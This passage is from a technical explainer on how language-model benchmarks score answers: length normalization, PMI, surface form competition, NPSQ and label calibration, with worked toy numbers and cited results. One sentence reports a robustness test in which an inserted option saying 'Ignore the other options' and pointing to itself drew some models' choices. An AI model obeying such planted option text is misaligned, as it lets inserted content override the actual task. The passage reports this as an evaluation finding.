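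Other tools differ in which tokens they count, and the term "perplexity" doesn't specify this. The manual page for OpenICL's *PPLInferencer*, a similar scorer in a toolkit for few-shot testing, describes it as "perplexity-based" without specifying whether the average includes the prompt's tokens. A test script for another toolkit, MindSpeed-LLM, on the code-sharing site GitCode does include them.

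In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, `perplexity()` covers all the input tokens, while `target_perplexity()` covers only the answer tokens at the end (UK AISI, *Perplexity*). This is the clearest arrangement, but if the tester specifies neither the answer nor its number of tokens, `target_perplexity()` defaults to an answer length of one token. For " liquid iron alloy", it would then measure only how predictable " alloy" is after " liquid iron".

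### Why dividing by length goes too far

Even an average over the right tokens can be biased. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects, so the test favours long answers instead of short ones.

A toy model (not Oostermeijer's) helps to explain how this happens. The beginning of an answer is usually the hardest part to predict, because the answer could go in many directions. Later tokens are easier, since the earlier ones narrow down what can follow. So suppose that a typical answer with $m$ tokens has a fixed cost $f$ for getting started and a smaller cost $b$ for each token:

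$$S = -(f + bm) \qquad\qquad \frac{S}{m} = -b - \frac{f}{m}$$

The raw score falls by $b$ with each additional token, while the average rises because it spreads the fixed penalty $f$ over more tokens. With $f = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, a one-token answer has a raw score and an average of −2.5, and a four-token answer has a raw score of −4.0 and an average of −1.0. The two answers are equally typical for their length, so a fair rule should treat them as equal, but the raw score favors the short one and the average favors the long one, each by 1.5.

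In this model, the average is fair only if $f = 0$, meaning every token is equally hard to predict. The raw score is fair only if $b = 0$, meaning additional tokens don't lower the score, as with the "ive" in "subjective". Most answers are probably somewhere in between. The size of the problem also depends on the test. If all the options to a question have the same number of tokens, the raw score and the per-token average lead to the same choice, and neither has a length bias. If one option is a word and another is a sentence, length can strongly bias both rules. Oostermeijer likewise relates the bias of each rule to the distribution of answer lengths.

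In the toy model, adding $b$ back for each token instead of dividing gives $S + bm = -f$ for both answers, so neither has an advantage. Oostermeijer proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which also removes effects that grow linearly with length. It calculates each candidate's posterior probability under an explicit prior over answer length, which specifies how likely each length is before the answers' content is considered.

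A simplified derivation, again not Oostermeijer's exact formula, shows how a prior over length relates to a bonus per token. The model's probability for an answer is the probability that the answer has $m$ tokens times the probability of that answer among all answers of that length.

$$P(y \mid x) = P(m \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid x, m)$$

The first factor is the source of the bias, since it reflects only how long the model expects the answer to be. The tester can replace it with a prior $\pi(m)$ of their own choice. In logarithms, and leaving out a constant that is the same for all candidates, the new score is:

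$$s_{\text{Bayes}}(y) = S - \log P(m \mid x) + \log \pi(m)$$

The score reduces to $S + bm$ if the model's length probabilities shrink by the same factor with each token, so that $P(m \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{-bm}$, and the tester considers all lengths equally likely. For the outer core, the scores are $-2.5 + b$ for " rock" and $-5.4 + 3b$ for " liquid iron alloy", so the longer answer scores higher if $b$ is above 1.45.

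That is the same threshold as in the whole-sequence example. Both methods add a bonus for each token, but whole-sequence perplexity takes the size of the bonus from the wording of the question, which is unrelated to how scores fall as answers get longer. A tester could get a better estimate from the answers themselves, for example by plotting the raw scores of all the candidates in a benchmark against their lengths and taking the slope of the best-fitting line.

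According to Oostermeijer, Bayesian accuracy needs no additional runs of the model, and its measured length bias was consistently lower than that of the raw and length-normalized scores across benchmarks and numbers of demonstrations. This is a good reason to try it, but not to expect higher accuracy. People who write exam questions often make the correct option longer because it needs qualifications to be strictly true. On such a test, a rule that favours long answers raises the score of a model that doesn't know the material.

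For the same reason, it's risky to choose whichever rule gives the highest accuracy. Brown and colleagues did something like this with GPT-3. They used the PMI score, which subtracts the log-probability the answer has without the question, only on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. EleutherAI points out that the only justification they gave was that it improved performance. It's more defensible to choose a rule for each benchmark in advance and apply it to every model. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses per-character averages for HellaSwag and the PMI score for ARC-Challenge, much as the OLMES standard does.

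### How often the rule decides the result

The difference in accuracy between two scoring rules can be much smaller than the share of questions on which they choose different options. Suppose a model scores 58% with the raw score and 60% with the per-character average. The two rules must have chosen different options on at least 2% of the questions. But if the raw score alone was right on 10% of the questions and the average alone was right on 12%, they disagreed on at least 22%. Both scores come from the same run of the model, so a tester can count the disagreements with almost no extra computation.

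Testers should at least report both accuracies. Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, do this for their small experimental model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, because the answers differ in length. The choice between averaging per character and per token also matters. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found with Qwen3 models that averaging per character often, but not always, gave higher accuracy than averaging per token on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and on PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks.

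For developers who compare training datasets, the more useful rule is the one that gives a clearer signal. Qian and colleagues compared pairs of test setups that differed in only one choice, such as how they corrected the scores. They wanted scores that rose during training, exceeded chance by a wide margin relative to the noise, and gave stable rankings from one checkpoint to the next. For their models with two billion parameters, the per-character average won 55% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean no advantage. Most of the gain was in the margin over chance, and the average had no advantage in Spanish. Dividing by characters is therefore a sensible default for small models, but the evidence for it is weak.

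In other cases the normalization rule can change the conclusion about a model. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, tested seven language models on a task from a board game. Each model is given a hidden pair of objects and has to hint at them by choosing a phrase from a fixed menu, such as "about the size of a football". Huynh scored the phrases under three rules for normalizing by tokens. In all 21 combinations of model and rule, the model's choices depended on the objects, but in 8 they matched the task no better than expected from random choices.

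If the rule had made no difference to any model's verdict, each model would have counted either three times or not at all, and the total would be a multiple of three. The total is eight, so at least one model must have looked random under one rule and different from random under another. Those two results could still be close, since a slight change can push a borderline result over the threshold for statistical significance.

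Models are also hard to compare because each may need a different correction. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) studied how well sentence probabilities match people's judgments of whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Length and word frequency strongly affect the models' probabilities but have little effect on people's judgments. Earlier studies corrected for this in the same way for every model, and Tjuatja and colleagues question whether one correction suits them all. In terms of the toy model, each language model may have its own $f$ and $b$. Dividing by length could then improve one model's results and worsen another's, even if both have learned the same answers.

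### Making all the answers equally long

Testers who write their own candidate answers can avoid most of these problems by giving them all the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the numerical precision they are running at, does this with candidates such as "16-bit". The raw score, the per-token average and whole-sequence perplexity then always rank the candidates the same way. However, testers have to recheck the token counts for each new tokenizer, and the method doesn't work for exams whose options are already fixed.

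Scoring only the letters of the options also makes the candidates equally long, but the length of the options can still influence the model if they appear in the prompt. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed this for models that take both images and text in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. They wrote long and short versions of the same options for photos of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food. The models tended to choose long options, whereas raw scores favor short ones. Dividing the score by the length of the letter can't correct this bias, because all the letters are equally long.

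Part of this effect may come from content, since the long options also describe more features of the picture. A cleaner comparison keeps the correct option short and changes only the wrong ones. On bird photos, with options that didn't name the species, GPT-4o scored 62.8% when all four options were short and 45.2% when the three wrong ones were long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% in both cases.

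## Several wordings of one answer compete for probability

The third premise was that a string's general likelihood doesn't decide the outcome. Dividing by length doesn't guarantee this, because two answers of equal length can differ greatly in how common they are. Free-text answers are also difficult to score because people can word the same answer in many ways, and the test lists only one of them.

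*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model that isn't shown the options is more likely to continue with "Bathtub" or "A bathtub". The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability on "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath", and the tester doesn't count it because "Bathtub" isn't an option. A model could therefore put nearly all its probability on answers that mean a bath and still score "Puddle" above "Whirlpool bath".

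Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Let $G_y$ be the set of all strings that mean the same as candidate $y$, including $y$ itself. The other wordings have a total probability of $P(G_y \mid x) - P(y \mid x)$, which is missing from the score of $y$. An ideal rule would choose the candidate with the highest $P(G_y \mid x)$, but nobody can list every wording of an answer.

### Subtracting the general likelihood

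The PMI score, which subtracts the candidate's log-probability without the question, is a workaround that doesn't need such a list:

$$s_{\text{PMI}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

A rare phrase starts from a low $P(y)$, so it can get a high PMI score without ever becoming probable. The score also has a second reading. The joint probability of a question and an answer can be written as $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ or as $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(x)P(y)$ gives:

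$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The question is the same for every candidate, so $P(x)$ doesn't affect the ranking, and ranking by PMI is the same as ranking by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. The tester then scores one fixed string, the question, and the candidates' wordings no longer compete with each other. This equivalence is exact for a single joint distribution, but a language model only predicts forward, so its estimate for a question placed after an answer can differ somewhat.

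In practice, $P(y)$ is hard to measure. Holtzman and colleagues found that the estimates varied wildly when the model got no context at all. They therefore keep a short piece of the prompt, which they call the domain premise, such as "the answer is:" for exam questions or "because" for causes. This gives the domain-conditional form:

$$s_{\text{DC}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})$$

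In the earlier question about the Earth's outer core, " rock" had a raw score of −2.5 and " liquid iron alloy" had −5.4. If their log-probabilities without the question are −4.0 and −6.0, their PMI scores are −2.5 + 4.0 = 1.5 and −5.4 + 6.0 = 0.6. The question makes " rock" about 4.5 times as probable and " liquid iron alloy" only 1.8 times, so the wrong answer still has the higher PMI score. The subtraction removes the lead of 2.0 that " rock" has as a common word, but it can't correct for the fact that a question about the Earth's interior also makes " rock" more likely.

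A different set of invented numbers shows how PMI can undo competition. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" always gets 2% of the probability of all the ways to say "bath", while "Puddle" gets 60% of the probability of all the ways to say "puddle":

| | Bath | Puddle |
|---|---|---|
| All wordings, given the question | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Listed wording, given the question | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| All wordings, without the question | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
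| Listed wording, without the question | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| PMI score of the listed wording | log 300 = 5.7 | log 40 = 3.7 |

"Puddle" has the highest raw score, and "Whirlpool bath" has the highest PMI. The 2% and 60% shares cancel in PMI because they are the same with and without the question. PMI therefore removes the effect of competition as long as the question doesn't change how the model divides an idea's probability among its wordings.

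PMI also removes the general probability of the idea itself. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low PMI score. If baths came up ten times as often without the question, all their wordings together would have a probability of 0.01. The PMI score of "Whirlpool bath" would then drop to log 30, or 3.4, and "Puddle" would win, although the model would still assign a bath 15 times the probability of a puddle given the question.

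### Where PMI helped and where it failed

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues tested PMI on base models, four sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-3, using 16 splits of 13 datasets, mostly without demonstrations. For every model, PMI was the best scoring rule or tied for best on at least 62% of the splits. It also mostly beat contextual calibration, a related correction for fixed labels. Some accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model follow, in percent. "Options alone" means choosing the option that is most probable after the domain premise, without the question.

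| Dataset | Guessing | Options alone | Raw score | Per-token average | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The gain on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is large, but some of it probably comes from how the test was written. The most common string is the right answer only 10.6% of the time, far less often than a random guess would be. Any rule that penalizes common strings will do better on such a test.

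On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the more common string is right more often than chance, so PMI discards useful information. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers in ARC-Easy, such as a statement that ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, and many of them are on topic but sound strange even without the context. A model can often pick out the human ending by how natural it sounds, but PMI removes that information. COPA, a test of causes and effects, is an exception, since PMI helped there even though scoring the options alone beat guessing.

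PMI also failed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but there it failed because the questions were too hard for these models. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%, and the only combination of rule and model that beat that by at least a point was PMI with the largest GPT-3, at 64.0%.

Demonstrations reduce the benefit of PMI scoring. With four demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.1% on CommonsenseQA with the raw score and 72.0% with PMI, a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 5.7 without demonstrations. The choice of domain premise may matter too. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that Brown and colleagues, who used only "Answer:" or "A:" as the premise, saw an improvement on just 5 of 17 datasets.

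Researchers still use PMI on some benchmarks. *Dual-objective Language Models* applies it to CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge but not to ARC-Easy, which is consistent with the 2021 results. Qian and colleagues compare it with other corrections on training checkpoints. PMI's weakness on ARC-Easy also appears in newer models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter English model that reached 71.6% on ARC-Easy with the raw score and 61.2% with PMI.

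### Whether competition is the cause

PMI could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to competing wordings, so Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by reversing COPA. One COPA question begins "The bar closed because" and offers the answers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the tester measures the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so".

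Reversed COPA has only one string to score, so the wording of that string can't favor either option. In the original version, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, making the second about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, "the bar closed" got about −12 after either time. The raw score, the per-token average and PMI also give identical results on reversed COPA, because the scored string has the same length and general likelihood for both options.

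Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the raw score and the average do worse than PMI. The accuracies support this only weakly. Across the eight models, the raw score's mean accuracy was 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI's was 74.8% on the originals. Removing competition therefore raised the raw score's accuracy by less than a point, while switching to PMI raised accuracy by about three. The reversed sentences may sound less natural, as Holtzman and colleagues suggest, and this could hide part of the gain. But the agreement between the rules follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about the cause.

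Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to bound the effect of competition. They add up the probability on all the listed options and check how much is left for other strings. Competition can't have changed the prediction if the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top option $\hat{y}$ and the runner-up $y_2$:

$$1 - \sum_{y} P(y \mid x) < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

For example, suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all went to other words for a puddle, adding it to "Puddle" would give only 0.45.

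They checked this condition for six models on three question-answering datasets. In the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't show the options, it held for at most about 20% of the questions, so competition could have affected most predictions. Listing the options shifted probability onto them. In the letter format with two demonstrations, the condition held for more than 95% of the questions with each of the three models fine-tuned after pretraining.

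If competition caused most of the errors, accuracy should have risen along with the probability on the options. It did for some models and fell for others. These are the results on CommonsenseQA with one demonstration for OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, and OpenAI's fine-tuned text-davinci-003:

| Model | Format | Probability on the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Cloze | 1.6% | 57.4% |
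| | Hybrid | 75.8% | 35.4% |
| | Letter | 97.3% | 18.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | Cloze | 13.6% | 71.4% |
| | Hybrid | 93.0% | 79.8% |
| | Letter | 99.9% | 79.4% |

OPT put nearly all its probability on the five answer letters but did no better than guessing, so a high probability on the options doesn't show that a model can answer the questions. The result is weaker evidence about competition in the cloze format, because listing the options also changes the task. The model has to choose from a list, which OPT seems to have been unable to do, and the resulting loss of accuracy could easily hide any gain from reduced competition.

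In the same experiments, PMI almost always raised accuracy in the cloze format, but it usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models when the prompt showed the options. For instance, it lowered the accuracy of Google's FLAN-T5-XXL on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 53.9% to 37.4% in the letter format without demonstrations. Once the options are in the prompt, the model no longer has to guess the wording, so PMI has little to correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend the cloze format with PMI for base models and the letter format without PMI for instruction-tuned models.

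Janeiro and colleagues tested competition more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 write up to five paraphrases of each option, then giving each option the score of its most probable wording. On ARC-Easy, adding paraphrases for only the correct answers raised the accuracy of the English model with one billion parameters from 72.3% to 79.9%. That comparison is unfair because the correct answer had up to six wordings and each wrong answer had only one. When all options had paraphrases, accuracy was 70.4%, slightly below the original 72.3%.

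This change is small because gains and losses partly offset each other, with 102 questions going from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In a question about identifying a mineral, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a raw score of −28.9. Its paraphrase, "Streak test", scored −10.6, enough to beat "Weigh the mineral" at −11.6. In another question, shortening the wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" to "distance traveled" raised its score from −20.8 to −4.4, above that of the correct answer.

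Janeiro and colleagues also tried summing the probabilities of the paraphrases, which comes closer to the ideal rule. This raised the eight-billion-parameter English model's score by 2.9 points on ARC-Challenge and lowered it by 3.1 on HellaSwag. Competition between wordings therefore decides the outcome of many individual questions, but it lowers the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones. Holtzman and colleagues' broader claim, that ordinary scoring underestimates what models can do, doesn't hold for every test.

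Competition between wordings can matter more when comparing models. Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. The first model led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy with ordinary scoring, but by only 0.1 with paraphrases. On HellaSwag, its 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point deficit. The first model probably led under ordinary scoring because the benchmarks' wording suited its training text better. If it had led because the translation lost information, adding paraphrases shouldn't have closed the gap.

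PMI doesn't seem to be a good substitute for paraphrases here. It only narrowed the ARC-Easy gap between an English and a Spanish model trained on the same content from 5.3 to 4.4 points. Part of that gap came from the English template around the Spanish questions, which PMI isn't meant to correct.

### When the options decide more than the question

Even without competing synonyms, a model may choose an option mostly because the string is likely in general. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure how often this happens. They score each option with the question removed and call this the choice-driven part of its score, and they call the rest the question-driven part. For raw scores in the cloze format, the question-driven part is the PMI score.

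They then take the two highest-scoring options, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and split the winner's lead in the same way:

$$\Delta_{\text{choice}} = \log P(y_1) - \log P(y_2) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{question}} = s_{\text{PMI}}(y_1) - s_{\text{PMI}}(y_2)$$

A decision counts as choice-sensitive if $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{question}}$. In the outer core example, " rock" leads by 2.9, of which 2.0 comes from the options and 0.9 from the question, so the decision is choice-sensitive.

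Cho and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. About 50 to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive in the cloze format, and 20 to 40% in the letter and hybrid formats. Neither length normalization nor more demonstrations helped. Instruction-tuned models had lower rates than their base versions in all but one case.

The test only shows that more than half of the winner's lead came from the options, and the question may have favored the same winner. With " rock", the options and the question both contribute positively to the lead, so removing the options' contribution wouldn't change the prediction. Cho and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they interpret these figures as the share of decisions that the options determine regardless of the question.

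Their remedy is the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

$$\text{NPSQ}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)}{-\log P(y)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{\log P(y)}$$

In the letter and hybrid formats, both probabilities are measured with the options in the prompt. The numerator is the PMI score, and the denominator is that score's maximum, reached when the question makes the answer certain. NPSQ is 1.5 / 4.0 = 0.375 for " rock" and 0.6 / 6.0 = 0.10 for " liquid iron alloy", so it also picks " rock". In the second form of the equation, NPSQ resembles length normalization, except that it divides the raw score by how unlikely the string is in general instead of by its length.

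To test how stable the scoring rules are, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with an irrelevant one. In the cloze format, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose "Hello, everyone." on 93% of HellaSwag questions when options were ranked by raw score, and accuracy fell by 54 points. The length-normalized score ranked a longer greeting first on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions. NPSQ ranked either greeting first less than 0.2% of the time.

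NPSQ was less stable when the prompt showed the options. In the letter format, the model chose an option that read "Ignore the other options" and named its own letter as the best answer in 27% of its MMLU predictions with the raw score and 10% with NPSQ. Mistral 7B's accuracy under NPSQ dropped noticeably in tests of this kind.

The near-perfect result with greetings comes from an easy test. A question about science hardly changes the probability of "Hello, everyone.", so any rule that measures the effect of the question should reject it. PMI would probably reject it too, but Cho and colleagues compared NPSQ only with the raw and length-normalized scores, so it isn't clear what the division adds.

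NPSQ gave higher accuracy than the other two rules in the cloze format and slightly lower accuracy in the letter and hybrid formats. The MMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct explain why. In the cloze format, the choice-driven part mostly did harm because only 32% of the choice-sensitive decisions were correct, compared with 60% in the letter format.

NPSQ also changed some rankings of the three model families. Cho and colleagues suggest that some models that looked strong may understand the questions less well than their accuracy implied. But a model can also assign a high probability to a statement without the question because it has learned that the statement is true, as with the stock answers in ARC-Easy. NPSQ does not count that knowledge.

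## Preferences for certain labels, and how they are corrected

A sentiment test uses the same two labels for every review, unlike an exam, where each question has its own answers. If a model gives " Positive" too high a probability regardless of the review, the third premise fails in the same way on every prediction. This makes the problem easier to fix, because the tester can measure the preference once and correct every prediction for it.

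The label prior is the probability a model gives a label before it has seen any informative input. One way to measure it is to replace the review with "N/A". When Zhao and colleagues did this after their two demonstrations, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability on the two labels, compared with the roughly 50% expected without a preference.

### Where the preferences come from

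In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the demonstrations, came last, or were common words. The last label could affect predictions more than the most frequent one. When the demonstrations were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

The order of the demonstrations therefore strongly affected accuracy. With four demonstrations from SST-2, the same model's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on which examples were used and how they were ordered. In one prompt with two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when it came last. GPT-3 also tended to favour labels that are common words on the web (a correlation of 0.67). On DBPedia, a set of texts on 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book"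 11 times as often as "artist".

Newer models still strongly prefer certain labels, but these three causes explain the preferences less well. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) varied the mix of labels among eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks, using Llama 2 and Mistral models. The mix made little difference until at least seven of the eight had the same label.

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with eight or nine billion parameters. Three of the models were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time. Word frequency did not predict which label a model would favour. When one word was much more common than the other,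 the model favoured the common one in 7 of 14 cases. The model's preference without demonstrations predicted this better, matching its preference with them in 33 of 45 cases.

The order of the demonstrations could also push a model away from the last label shown. Llama 3 8B Instruct leaned strongly toward "true" when the demonstrations were evenly split between the two labels and ended with "false". The preference nearly disappeared when the prompt had one more "true" example at the end.

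A model that gives every text the same label scores 50% on a balanced two-way test, which looks like guessing, but it may still have information about the texts. In Guo and Yuan's test, Llama 3 labeled 91% of film reviews positive when given eight balanced demonstrations. Their prompts had no instruction, which may have made the skew worse. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did well on film reviews in Krishna Kumar's test, which included an instruction.

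### Measuring the prior with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which they compare to zeroing a scale. The tester runs the prompt once with the review and once with an empty input such as "N/A", keeping the template and the demonstrations the same. Each time, they rescale the label probabilities so that they add up to 1. Then they divide each label's probability after the review by its probability after the empty input, and choose the label with the highest ratio:

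$$r(c) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c \mid x_{\varnothing})}$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt with the review, and $x_{\varnothing}$ is the same prompt with the empty input. An invented example:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability after "N/A" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The correction changes the prediction from positive to negative. The model assigned "positive" a higher probability than "negative", but the probability of "positive" was lower with the review than without it, so the review counted as evidence for "negative".

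With two labels, the correction only moves the probability threshold for predicting "positive", in this case from 0.50 to 0.75. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) describes its own correction the same way. Moving the threshold can help a lot if the model ranks the reviews well but scores them all too high. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would reach 94% accuracy with a threshold of 0.68. But if a model gives bad reviews a higher positive score than good ones, no threshold can fix that. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes the earlier corrections because they can shift a model's decision boundary but can't change its orientation.

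If the labels are single tokens, contextual calibration ranks them in the same order as the PMI score does with the same empty input. Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of the raw label probabilities, which the tester divides by to make them add up to 1. Then:

$$\log r(c) = \underbrace{\log P(v(c) \mid x) - \log P(v(c) \mid x_{\varnothing})}_{\text{PMI score}} - \log Z(x) + \log Z(x_{\varnothing})$$

The last two terms are the same for every label, so they don't affect the ranking. In practice, the two methods usually differ in what their empty prompt contains. Holtzman and colleagues kept only a short phrase such as "the answer is:", whereas contextual calibration keeps all the demonstrations and so also captures the preferences they cause.

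The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy without demonstrations on AG News, the dataset with four news topics, from 43.9% to 73.9%. It raised the smallest model's accuracy on SST-2 with eight demonstrations from 54.0% to 82.0%. The gain depended on the empty input. In one SST-2 test with an uncorrected accuracy of 66.5%, using "the" as the empty input gave 69.1%, "N/A" gave 74.2%, and "the man." gave 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs, which gave 79.0%.

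### Real texts in place of "N/A"

Even "N/A" isn't entirely neutral. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that using it to correct GPT-J's predictions on sentiment tasks biased them toward "positive", presumably because "N/A" sounds slightly negative. The problem is worse for tasks that compare two texts. If both slots contain "N/A", the texts match, which may make the model more likely to predict that one follows from the other.

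In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Calibrating with an empty input can also miss label preferences that come from the subject matter. When Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random English words in a hate speech detection task, it showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral". With random words from the dataset's tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were almost equally frequent. Their remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces the empty input with random words from the dataset. The tester draws as many words as an average test text has, records the label probabilities, and repeats this 20 times. The label probabilities for each real test text are then divided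 by the average of those 20 results.

On three sets of tweets, GPT-J without demonstrations had an average macro-F1 of 56.0. Contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9, while domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the task's texts, raised it to 65.9. But random words don't prevent such a drop on tasks with paired texts. On QNLI, domain-context calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's score to 65.6%.

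Batch calibration, Zhou and colleagues' own method, does without artificial inputs. The tester scores a batch of real test examples, averages the probabilities for each label, and uses the averages as the label prior:

$$\hat{P}(c) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(c \mid x_i)$$

This requires no extra model runs and no labelled data. About ten examples were enough for good results. It raised average accuracy across 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-S reached 82.5% on QNLI.

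Guo and Yuan tried the corrections on 45 set-ups in which a model had given nearly all texts the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 and a version of PMI repaired 4. Batch calibration balanced the predictions in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. Accuracy is the better measure here, because batch calibration subtracts the average score, which tends to balance the predictions whether or not the scores contain information about the texts. In the other nine set-ups, the scores contained no usable information about the texts once the preference was removed.

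In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had models look for anomalies in computer logs, half of which were normal. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently made the predictions more balanced. One possible reason is that a few extreme scores can move the average far from the middle of the scores.

### When one label really is more common

All of these corrections replace the model's label prior with equal probabilities for all labels. This is reasonable if each label is correct equally often. If testers know the true share $\pi(c)$ of each label, they can multiply each ratio $r(c)$ by it and choose the label with the highest product. In the example with the ratios 0.8 and 1.6, suppose 90% of the reviews are positive. The products are then 0.72 for "positive" and 0.16 for "negative", so the prediction changes back to positive. But testers rarely know the true shares.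 *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* names the assumption of equal shares as its main limitation, and reports that attempts to estimate the true shares from a few examples mostly failed.

For batch calibration, unbalanced data cause a further problem, since the average over a batch reflects the true shares as well as the model's preference. Consider a made-up model that classifies all of 100 reviews correctly:

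| Reviews | Correct label | Probability of "positive" | Raw prediction | After batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | positive | 0.95 | positive | positive |
| 10 | positive | 0.70 | positive | negative |
| 10 | negative | 0.20 | negative | negative |

The average probability of "positive" is 0.85, so that becomes the new threshold. Ten lukewarm but positive reviews fall below it, and accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. The average was high because most of the reviews were positive, not because the model had a preference that needed correcting. Domain-context calibration has a similar weakness, since random words from mostly positive reviews tend to sound positive.

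How much this matters on real data depends on how many examples lie between the old threshold and the new one. Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. Both datasets ask whether two texts mean the same, and in both, one answer is correct well over half the time. Batch calibration raised the accuracy of the smaller PaLM 2-S on the same datasets by 3.6 and 7.6 points, so the smaller model's label preferences had probably reduced its accuracy more than the wrong assumption did. The correction also didn't lower accuracy on BoolQ, where one answer is more common too.

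Macro-F1 gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, so a correction that makes the model predict the rare class more often can raise macro-F1 while lowering accuracy.

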